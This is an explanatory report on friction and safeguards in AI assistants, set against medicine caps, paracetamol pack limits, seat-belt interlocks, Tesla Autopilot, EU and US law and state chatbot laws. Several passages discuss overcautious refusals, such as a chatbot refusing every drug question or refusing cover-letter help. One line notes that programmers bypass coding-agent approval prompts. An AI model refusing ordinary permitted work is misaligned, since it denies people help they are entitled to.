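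Most people regularly use only one assistant. The July edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86% of American users opened only one chatbot app at least five times a month, while 11% opened two and 3% opened three or more. Blacker's *Gen AI Chatbots* (February 2026) gave a looser estimate that about 20% used at least two apps.

Apptopia also looked at people who installed a second assistant. In three of the four combinations it studied, they then spent more time in their original app. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who then spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. However, Apptopia averaged the time over people who opened the app that day, so the results exclude anyone who had stopped using it altogether and mostly describe people who kept both apps.

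Some users do switch assistants, or at least new users choose different ones. ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot app users in the United States fell from 45.3% in January 2026 to 38.1% in April, while Claude's rose from 1.5% to 13.1%, according to the May edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). A falling share doesn't always mean that people are leaving. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) shows ChatGPT passing a billion monthly app users in May, two months after its share of all users worldwide first fell below half.

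None of these figures measures the effect of friction alone. Apptopia suggests that people stay with one assistant because the leading products are similar. If one of them began refusing medical questions, it would differ from the others, and its users might be less loyal than they seem.

A user can also take a single request to another assistant without giving up the first. In PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, 66% of those surveyed used ChatGPT to plan travel and 57% used Gemini, so at least 23% used both. Someone could likewise keep ChatGPT for everyday use and ask Gemini only the question that ChatGPT declined, in which case OpenAI would keep the customer despite the refusal.

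Convenience may keep some people using the assistant they already have. PYMNTS found that 73% of Android users of AI platforms reported using Gemini, compared with 49% of iPhone users, and attributed the gap mainly to default placement. A company whose assistant comes with the phone can probably add friction before its rivals do without losing many users.

### Companies that kept a costly limit

Anthropic showed in February 2026 that a company can refuse valuable business and gain customers. It would not drop its limits on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that ChatGPT uninstalls in the United States rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. Claude's American downloads rose 51% the same day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude became the most popular iPhone app.

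ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by only about 2% from the previous week, a much smaller effect than the figure for uninstalls suggests. The episode is also weak evidence about friction, because Anthropic's limit made nothing slower or harder for ordinary users, who could approve of the company's principles without giving anything up.

In October 2025, Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, a feature that might have brought in money. OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). TechSpot links the investors' concerns to the legal threats that xAI faced over sexual images made by its chatbot, Grok. OpenAI was also cutting other side projects to concentrate on business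 customers, so safety was not the only reason.

The safeguards that pass some Claude Fable 5 requests to a weaker model are a closer comparison, because users run into them directly. But these safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, and people may accept a limit meant to prevent biological weapons more readily than one meant to check their own judgement about aspirin.

These cases show that a company can keep a limit its rivals lack, at least when investors, business customers or the public support it. The argument against moving first is strongest for refusals of common requests, because users notice them immediately and another free assistant will answer. It is much weaker for a rare warning or a single question about other medicines, which takes most users a few seconds. A company could test whether such a step drives users away by adding it for a random group and comparing that group's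 cancellations with other users' over several months. It would also have to ask both groups whether they had taken their questions to a rival.

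## What product safety rules achieved with barriers, limits and warnings

If only one company adds friction, it risks losing users to rivals. A safety rule that applies to every company removes much of that risk, and governments have imposed such rules on medicines and cars for more than fifty years. Researchers have counted deaths before and after some of these rules took effect, but nobody has yet done this for an AI assistant.

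### Design, guard, warn

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and the person, and they use warnings only for the danger that remains. With a medicine that could poison a toddler, the maker might switch to a less toxic drug. Otherwise, it can fit a cap that toddlers can't open, and the label can tell parents to keep the bottle out of reach. The order reflects how much each measure depends on people. A less toxic drug is safer even if nobody pays attention, but a cap protects only if someone closes it, and a label only if someone reads and follows it.

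American product liability law also favors safer design over warnings. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's summary of the law, is not binding, but courts often follow it. Under comment l to its section 2, a warning does not excuse a maker who could reasonably have designed the risk out of the product. The comment's reasons are that some users never see a warning, and others are inattentive or have little motivation to follow it. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

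The Texas Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic was injured when a 16-inch tire exploded as he mounted it on a slightly larger rim, although a label on the tire warned against doing so. The court upheld a finding that the tire was defective, because a safer design for its inner edge was available.

By this order of preference, a standing reminder to check important information is the weakest safeguard an assistant can have, and removing a tool the assistant doesn't need is among the strongest. A confirmation step is a guard, but the user can get past it with a click. The word "reasonably" matters because removing a hazard can also remove the benefit, as when one chatbot refused every question about drugs.

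### Child-resistant medicine caps

In 1972, American regulators began requiring protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs, and the requirement now covers most oral prescription drugs. *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005), a guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes rules that require the packaging to be both child-resistant and adult-friendly. A push-and-turn cap meets both conditions without anyone having to check who is holding the bottle, because most adults can manage the movement and most toddlers can't.

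The main evidence that the caps worked comes from *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (Rodgers, 1996). Rodgers, an economist at the commission, examined the yearly rate at which American children under five died after accidentally swallowing prescription drugs, from 1964 to 1992. Rodgers used a regression model to estimate how far the rate fell below its expected level once the caps were in use, allowing for the general trend in child safety and for prescription drug use. The estimated reduction was up to 45%, or about 460 fewer deaths between 1974 and 1992.

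With aspirin included, CPSC's *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993) estimates that child-resistant caps may have saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. Accidental deaths of children were falling anyway, so a simple before-and-after count would have credited the caps with some of that decline. According to CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, the estimate accounts for both this decline and changes in how much medicine people used.

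The economist Kip Viscusi disagreed. He found that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates, and that the rate at which children swallowed painkillers had risen since 1972. He attributed this to parents becoming careless. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open, and others left bottles within reach because they thought they were childproof.

In a set of poisoning incidents described by the CDC, the US public health agency, 18% involved a medicine bottle that nobody had closed properly, and in another 25% someone had moved the medicine to a different container. These figures show how the protection can fail, but not whether the caps made parents more careless, because people also left bottles open before 1972. An upward shift in painkiller poisonings could also be partly due to people keeping more painkillers at home.

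Rodgers and Viscusi also measured different outcomes, with Rodgers counting deaths from prescription drugs and Viscusi looking at how often children swallowed painkillers. Both could be right if the caps slow children down enough that they swallow fewer tablets before a parent arrives. Neither compared families with and without the caps, so both results depend on how accurately a model estimates what would have happened without them. Deaths are the more important outcome, and the evidence on them favours the caps.

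Viscusi's argument applies more strongly to an assistant because users can't see which dangerous questions its maker has missed, whereas a parent can check whether a cap is on.

### Britain's limit on paracetamol packs

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is a safe painkiller at the right dose, but an overdose can destroy the liver. In September 1998, the British government limited how much of it people could buy at once. According to *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan and colleagues, 2007), pharmacies could sell packs of up to 32 tablets, and other shops packs of up to 16. By law, nobody could buy more than 100 tablets at a time without a prescription, and industry and retailers voluntarily agreed to a limit of 32. The government limited aspirin in a similar way to keep people from switching to it.

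The limit is meant for people who overdose on impulse, using whatever is in the house. Anyone determined to collect a large number of tablets can still visit several shops. The limit barely inconveniences someone with a headache, since 16 standard tablets last two days at the maximum adult dose.

Deaths attributed to paracetamol in England and Wales fell by 27% after the rule limiting pack sizes, from an average of 212 a year in the six years before it to 154 a year afterward (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*). But Morgan and colleagues, who produced these figures, found little evidence that the rule caused the fall.

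The study used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in deaths before a rule with the trend after it. It also checked whether deaths had fallen from other kinds of poisoning, which the rule should not have affected. If those deaths had dropped by 20% over the same years, paracetamol deaths would have fallen to about 170 a year without any rule, and only 16 of the 58 deaths avoided each year would be due to smaller packs. The dispute is therefore mostly about which other deaths make a fair comparison. Aspirin deaths are unsuitable because the same rule limited aspirin.

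Longer follow-up strengthened the case for the limit. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol*, studied deaths in England and Wales for more than 11 years after the change. They estimated that paracetamol deaths recorded by coroners as suicide or undetermined fell by 43%, or 765 deaths. The estimate changed little when they allowed for trends in other poisonings and in suicide overall. They also found 61% fewer liver transplant registrations for paracetamol poisoning.

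Scotland had the same rule from the same date, but *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that the benefits seen in England and Wales did not appear there. Labels and other packaging also changed at about the same time, so smaller packs may not explain all of the benefit. In 2001, Ireland adopted stricter limits of 24 tablets in pharmacies and 12 elsewhere, with only one pack per sale. Calls to its poisons centre suggested that people took smaller overdoses in the first two years.

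Despite the limit, Scottish hospitals still admit about 5,800 people a year with paracetamol poisoning, according to *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study of hospital records, supports smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses, but suggests they are unlikely to stop people from poisoning themselves again. It also found that accidental poisonings led to liver injury and death more often than intentional ones.

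The limit probably saved lives in England and Wales, though the number is uncertain. It did not rely on anyone reading a warning or on shop assistants judging who was at risk.

### The seat-belt interlock

American cars had seat belts by the mid-1960s, but few people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first required a warning light and buzzer on cars without automatic crash protection. Drivers soon learned to silence the buzzer by buckling the belt behind them. NHTSA therefore required 1974 models to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats sat down and then fastened their belts.

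Belt use rose sharply. A study quoted in the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) observed drivers at 138 sites and found that 59% of those in 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars. But the effect faded. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) reported observations of drivers and front-seat passengers in 19 cities. Between February 1974 and June 1975, the share wearing at least a lap belt fell from 76% to 43% in 1974 cars and from 27% to 20% in 1973 cars.

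People in the interlock cars were therefore still about twice as likely to wear a belt after 17 months. Some of that difference may be due to the newer cars' combined lap and shoulder belt. The new belt design probably also explains much of the survey's most striking result, that people in 1974 cars were more than ten times as likely to wear both belts properly.

Congress did not wait for these results. Many drivers resented being forced to buckle up, and some wrote to their representatives. In 1974, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Carmakers then changed their systems partway through the 1975 model year, which gave Westefeld and Phillips a chance to compare several designs. They interviewed drivers by telephone:

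| System in the car when delivered | Still intact at the interview | Drivers who said they wore a belt |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 52% | 50% |
| Light and buzzer that continued until the belt was fastened | 80% | 70% |
| Light and buzzer that stopped after 4 to 8 seconds | 96% | 33% |
| No warning system | | 24% |

The persistent reminder did better than the interlock, although it was the weaker measure. Cars with only the reminder were built with the same system but shipped with the interlock disconnected. Drivers could start them without fastening a belt, so they had less reason to tamper with the system. Most people who disabled the interlock also lost the reminder, and 36% of the cars delivered with an interlock had no working warning system by the time of the interview.

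Buyers were not randomly assigned to the systems, and the drivers with the persistent reminder had owned their cars for a slightly shorter time. But roadside observations of a smaller group of the same drivers gave a similar result, with 65% wearing a belt in cars with the persistent reminder and 50% in cars with the interlock.

NHTSA could have anticipated the problems with the seat belt interlock from the only study it funded before requiring the device. In that study, drivers of rental cars wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and about 50% with only a reminder, a difference that was not statistically significant. About a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

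The eight-second reminder that replaced it was far less effective. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers wore both belts in rental cars with the new reminder, compared with 12.8% in cars without one. Congress had banned the effective reminder along with the unpopular block, and the eight-second version was still the standard in 2004. By then, about three quarters of Americans wore belts, mainly because state laws required it and police enforced them.

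Later research also supports persistent reminders. *The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock* (Kidd and Singer, 2019) studied 49 drivers who sometimes went without a seat belt and had recently been ticketed for it. Each drove two cars, one week per car. One design limited the car to 15 miles an hour, which is less restrictive than preventing it from starting. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that persistent reminders raised belt use by as much as 34%, matching the increase from the speed limiter.

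Programmers evade a coding agent's approval prompts in much the same way, so an unpopular step can lead people to lose protection they would have accepted. Makers should therefore measure both how a safeguard performs on the first day and how many people still have it switched on a year later.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must always supervise it. The car checked the driver's attention mainly by sensing hands on the wheel. Chen and Schmidt treat this requirement as friction that prompts useful action.

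NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports on 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially suspected of playing a part. The agency set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, for which Tesla did not recommend the system. In the remaining 111, the driver appeared to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident.

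NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In law, reasonably foreseeable misuse means use outside a product's intended purpose that a maker should expect from ordinary human behaviour. The agency blamed the combination of a capable system and weak controls on how people used it.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 frontal Tesla crashes with suitable data. In a partly different group of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's test of attention. Drivers can keep a hand on the wheel without watching the road, just as users can click "approve" without reading.

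Some of Autopilot's friction also discouraged drivers from taking part in driving, which the system needed them to do. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, they met resistance, and then the steering assistance switched off. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while competitors used words such as "assist".

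NHTSA studied individual crashes and did not calculate a crash rate, so its investigation doesn't show whether people crashed more often with Autopilot than they would have without it. Tesla publishes favourable comparisons, but these typically count only crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police, and Tesla's own data missed some severe ones. NHTSA reached a narrower, better-supported conclusion that attentive drivers could have avoided many of these crashes or made them less severe, and that the controls did not keep drivers attentive.

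NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) states that the agency's talks with Tesla began on 16 October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their software. According to the recall notice, quoted by the news site Teslarati, the update would add more prominent alerts, extra checks when people used the steering feature outside controlled-access highways, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars by January 2026.

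It is still unclear whether the update worked. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update, none with reported injuries. Owners had to opt in to part of the fix, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

Twenty crashes in a little over four months is fewer than five a month. In the last year of the earlier analysis, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. But cars received the update gradually and crash reports can arrive late, so this comparison doesn't show that the fix worked.

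NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result. Autopilot was still under investigation when the agency opened a separate inquiry into 2.9 million cars with Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software, according to CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software*. NHTSA has also stepped up an inquiry into how that software performs in poor visibility. A letter from Senator Markey's office cites a California judge's December 2025 finding that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively.

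Another Tesla investigation, into the Smart Summon feature that lets an owner call the car across a parking lot, ended with less dispute. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the inquiry in April after Tesla had released six software updates. The agency found no injuries and required no recall. Slow driving in parking lots limited the damage whatever the owner was doing. This narrow scope gave Smart Summon a safety margin that a system lacks if it supervises itself poorly at highway speed.

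### Medicines prescribed off-label

Rules for medicines can also limit the maker while leaving expert users free. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine for particular uses based on trials. The maker may generally promote it only for those uses, although the courts have protected some truthful statements about other uses. Doctors can also prescribe it for unapproved uses they judge appropriate, which is called off-label use. For example, they often prescribe amitriptyline, which is approved as an antidepressant, for nerve pain.

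This lets patients benefit before a company has paid for another trial, and some uses will never get one because the drug is old and cheap. But doctors may also prescribe a drug when there is little evidence that it works, and the system relies on them to tell the difference. They have medical training, can examine the patient and follow up later, and may lose their licence or face a lawsuit if they are careless. Patients usually can't get the drug without them.

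A general assistant has no obvious equivalent of the doctor, but others can sometimes fill that role. A pharmacist can do so when asking about escitalopram and aspirin with the patient's record open. So can a company that builds a product on someone else's model, if it tests the product and takes responsibility for the results. An employer can decide which tasks its staff may give an agent, though an administrator who understands software may know little about medicine.

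When a member of the public uses a consumer app, nobody fills the doctor's role of checking the answer. Users know their own circumstances and bear the consequences, but they often can't judge the answer. A second AI model can check the first, but it can't examine the patient or lose a medical licence for a mistake. The maker remains, but its position differs from a drug company's. A drug company that doesn't promote an off-label use also doesn't hand the drug to anyone who asks for it, whereas an assistant's maker can describe its health feature as unsuitable for diagnosis while the assistant goes on answering people who want a diagnosis.

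A rule that limited only what makers advertise would therefore be much less effective for assistants than for medicines. Either the assistant would have to treat untested uses differently when people ask for them, or someone qualified would have to review the answer before the user acts on it. Referring the user to a pharmacist can provide that review, but only if the user goes.

### What carries over to an assistant

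Caps and pack limits each blocked one known physical route to harm, and ordinary users hardly noticed the inconvenience. The closest match among AI assistants is an agent that acts in the world. Its maker could limit how many tablets it may order in a week, or how much money it may move in a day. Such a limit holds even if the user doesn't read the prompt and the model misinterprets the request. It wouldn't catch a dangerous interaction between two drugs in normal quantities, but it would contain the damage from a mistake. It would also inconvenience few users, because few people need 200 tablets in a week.

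An AI assistant's answers are much harder to guard than a pill bottle. A toddler has to open the bottle to reach the tablets, but an assistant can give bad advice about aspirin when asked about a headache, a travel checklist or a relative's prescriptions. A child-resistant cap also works because adults can do things with their hands that toddlers can't. A pharmacist and a frightened patient can type the same question, so a barrier that depends on the wording can't stop one without stopping the other.

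Assistants also change much faster than medicines. Rodgers had 29 years of deaths to analyse, and Hawton and colleagues had more than 11 years of data after the pack limit, during which paracetamol tablets stayed the same. No assistant will stay the same for that long. Tesla also released further updates related to NHTSA's concerns outside the recall, which makes it harder to tell what the recall achieved.

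Software makers have an advantage over these regulators because they can run A/B tests. The dispute over paracetamol lasted for years because nobody could observe the same country without the rule. Rare deaths would still be hard to count, even with A/B tests.

The remaining difficulty is that users can easily switch to a close substitute. The British government limited aspirin along with paracetamol, so someone who wanted more tablets had to go to another shop, and that trip may have been enough to interrupt an impulse. An assistant's user can paste a refused question into a rival product in seconds, or run a model on their own computer that no company can switch off. A rule covering every major assistant would close the easier of these routes. It would be most likely to last if the step it required were rare and quick, since the seat-belt interlock lasted barely a year even though it covered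 every new car.

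## How current law treats intended use and required warnings

Few safety rules yet cover every major assistant. Most existing laws that might apply start from a product's intended purpose, which is the use its maker presents it for.

Regulating by intended use works well for ordinary products. A regulator can't test a wristband against everything people might do with it, so the maker's description determines which tests matter. A wrong count does little harm if a company sells the wristband for counting steps, but a company that sells the same wristband for detecting an irregular heartbeat has to show that patients and doctors can act on the readings.

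A general assistant has no single intended purpose to test. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes the resulting dispute. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, suggests that a provider can distinguish between designing a system for a risky use and merely not preventing that use. Regulators might reply that a provider who permits the use has accepted it as part of the product. A company benefits from being vague about what its assistant is for under the first reading, while the second could lead the law to treat one assistant as a recruitment tool, a credit scorer and an exam marker.

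### Paragraph 12 of the EU's draft guidelines

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and democratic processes. Providers must manage risks and control the quality of their data, among other duties. They can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they fail to comply.

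In May 2026, the European Commission proposed in paragraph 12 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* that the intended purpose of a system such as a general assistant would include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

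The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed assistants have high-risk purposes. It points out that many providers openly advertise their assistants for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

Take a hypothetical provider whose terms forbid using its assistant in hiring decisions, while its website shows a recruiter using it to rank 200 applicants. To keep the assistant out of the high-risk class, the provider would have to make changes like these:

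| Material | Now | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Shows a recruiter ranking applicants | Shows a recruiter scheduling interviews |
| Terms of service | Forbid "hiring decisions" | Name ranking, scoring and filtering applicants |
| Sales presentations | Promise faster shortlists | State the same exclusion as the terms |
| Technical documentation | Describes a tool for any business task | Lists the excluded uses |
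| The assistant itself | Ranks applicants on request | Declines to rank them |

Paragraph 12 covers how providers describe a system, so it directly supports the first four changes. The fifth change goes beyond the paragraph's wording, but another part of the draft gives it some support. According to *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), the draft keeps a general chatbot out of the high-risk class for elections if the chatbot clearly replies that it can't give voting advice. EPD infers that a chatbot without such a safeguard could count as a voter advice tool, and wants the Commission to state which safeguards are sufficient.

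A refusal could therefore spare a provider heavy legal duties, which gives companies a new commercial reason to keep it. The election category is based on influence over voters rather than accuracy, so a chatbot that provides only neutral facts about how, when and where to vote stays outside the high-risk class, even if it gives a wrong registration deadline. Assistants gave wrong or outdated answers to such questions before the 2026 midterms.

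The refusal in the last row of the table can be narrow. The Act exempts some systems that do only procedural or preparatory work, if they don't profile people. DLA Piper's examples are organising CV data and planning interviews. The assistant could still help a recruiter with those tasks, but a provider who relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

A provider that wants recruiters as customers could instead build a scoped mode for them, with its own tests and documentation, and have the general assistant direct them there. It is unclear whether this would keep the general assistant from being classified as high-risk. CEE Legal Matters asks whether letting a few valued clients screen CVs would make all of ChatGPT high-risk, or only the version they use. Two separately documented products should be easier to defend than one product with private exceptions.

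Employers also have a stake in how the assistant behaves. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose and so makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, calls this a "massive time bomb" because one employee who screens CVs with a general assistant might trigger those duties without management knowing. An assistant that declined to screen the CVs would protect the employer better than a clause the employee had never read.

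### The industry's objections

Borak (2026) reports in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups say the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk. BSA, a software industry association, makes the most detailed case in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It argues that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use, and that paragraph 12 therefore turns a test of purpose into a test of capability.

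The objection has some merit, because "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" covers nearly everything a good assistant can do. But BSA overstates what is required. Under paragraph 12, a provider has to exclude high-risk uses consistently in what it publishes, but it doesn't have to stop every user who ignores the exclusion. BSA also wants the Commission to delete the sentence about foreseeable uses. That alone would change less than BSA hopes, because under the preceding sentence, high-risk uses would still count as intended when a provider markets a system for everything.

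BSA's request for examples is more persuasive. Its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) asks the Commission to illustrate when limits in contracts and documentation are enough. Without examples, a cautious provider might have its assistant refuse anything that mentions a job application, including an applicant's request for help with a cover letter.

### Health advice and the dates

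The question about aspirin and escitalopram does not fit well into any of Annex III's eight areas, which cover triaging emergency patients but not everyday advice about medicines. A health assistant would more likely become high-risk through the Act's other route, which covers AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Whether medical device law applies also depends on a product's intended purpose, and the European Commission confirms that the AI Act doesn't extend that law to new products.

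An AI system in a regulated product can be a safety component either because its maker intended it to be one or because its failure could be dangerous. The draft gives the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A stand-alone assistant that approves a dangerous dose falls outside this rule unless it is a medical device or part of a regulated product.

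The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026 and had apparently not done so by 5 December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duties start later than lawmakers first planned. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for the Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then and that the rest were still in development. A provider that wants to validate a use now has to decide for itself how much testing is enough.

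### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive widens companies' liability for harm and expressly includes software and AI systems. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product and its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, which explain how to interpret the directive, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Because OpenAI offers a health feature, it would struggle to argue that a question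 about two medicines was unforeseeable.

Under the recitals, a warning also can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A maker can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person either. The American *Restatement* treats warnings similarly when a safer design was reasonable. A specific warning may still help a maker, because a product's presentation affects what people can expect from it, but a standing reminder that the assistant makes mistakes offers little protection.

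Makers can also argue that the directive does not cover the harm. It covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, so someone who misses an election or wastes an afternoon because of bad advice cannot claim compensation under it.

A more serious obstacle is that the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave a horseradish poultice on the skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

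An assistant's maker could argue that a bad answer about aspirin is the same kind of thing. The patient could reply that the fault is in the software, because nobody wrote the answer in advance and the software produced it from the patient's own details. The patient's argument seems better, especially if tests had already shown that the assistant handles drug interactions badly, but the Court of Justice has not yet decided this.

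The directive makes such a case easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or has broken a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it too hard for the injured person to prove. However, releasing a better product later, such as a safer model, doesn't by itself show that the earlier one was defective.

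### The FDA's guidance and ChatGPT Health

American law defines a medical device partly by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised two guidance documents that explain which health software it will not regulate.

The policy on general wellness products covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and make no claim to diagnose or treat disease. The revision extended it to more wearable devices that estimate measures such as blood pressure, as long as their makers don't present the readings as a basis for treatment. An assistant that explains a month of sleep data could fit this policy, but advice on combining aspirin with an antidepressant is much harder to describe as wellness.

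The other document covers clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. Congress excluded such software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, support a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. In January, the FDA also relaxed its approach to tools that offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

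A consumer assistant doesn't qualify for this exclusion, however well it explains its reasoning, because the patient using it is not a health professional. The law allows more freedom when someone qualified stands between the product and the patient, as it does with off-label prescribing.

That leaves the legal status of ChatGPT Health in doubt. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Harvard students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that OpenAI's disclaimer of diagnosis and treatment does not settle the matter, because the FDA can infer intended use from any relevant source, including a product's design and how customers use it. They expect people to use Health to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI has not built guardrails against that, they argue, the omission is part of the design and therefore evidence of intent.

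Martin and Peile are right that a disclaimer alone can't decide the question. Their inference from missing guardrails is weaker, because the same reasoning could classify a search engine as a medical device if it lets people look up symptoms. FDA rules also limit how much the agency can infer from a maker's knowledge that health professionals use an authorised device for something else. That protection doesn't clearly extend to consumers using an unauthorised chatbot, but it suggests that a maker's knowledge of how people use its product is, by itself, weak evidence of intended use.

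OpenAI's own publicity may matter more. In July, the company claimed that its latest models nearly always recommend emergency care correctly. The FDA could treat that claim as evidence that OpenAI offers ChatGPT for judging how serious symptoms are.

Even if ChatGPT Health is a device, the FDA may choose not to enforce its device requirements. Under a separate policy, the agency does not enforce them against some simple symptom checkers that suggest when to see a doctor, although these may meet the legal definition of a device. ChatGPT Health does far more than work through a checklist, so the policy may not cover it.

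### Reminder laws in California and New York

The EU and FDA rules let companies decide what friction to add. California and New York instead require a specific step for companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Systems covered | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, using memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal conversation |
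| Who must get repeated reminders | Users the company knows are minors | All users |
| How often | At least every three hours | At the start, though no more than once a day, then at least every three hours |
| What the reminder covers | The chatbot is AI, and the user should take a break | The user is not talking to a human |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

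California also requires a notice for adults if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human. Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

California's definition could easily include a general assistant because it depends on what the chatbot can do. It exempts chatbots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people also use ChatGPT for companionship. New York's definition depends more on design. A general assistant that remembers its users and discusses personal matters comes close to meeting it, but the maker could argue that the assistant was not designed to simulate a relationship.

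The three-hour interval applies to continuing interactions. If a short break resets the clock, someone who chats for two and a half hours each morning, afternoon and evening could use the chatbot for seven and a half hours a day without seeing the repeated reminder. Counting total daily use would close that gap, although it is doubtful whether repeating the reminder helps people at all.

New York leaves enforcement to one public office, which can act before anyone proves an injury. California lets individuals sue, but they must show that the violation harmed them. Harm is hard to show when the violation is a missing pop-up, because the user already knew much of the information it would have contained.

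In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. The order can't repeal state laws, but a court might strike them down or Congress might override them.

### What the states allege against OpenAI

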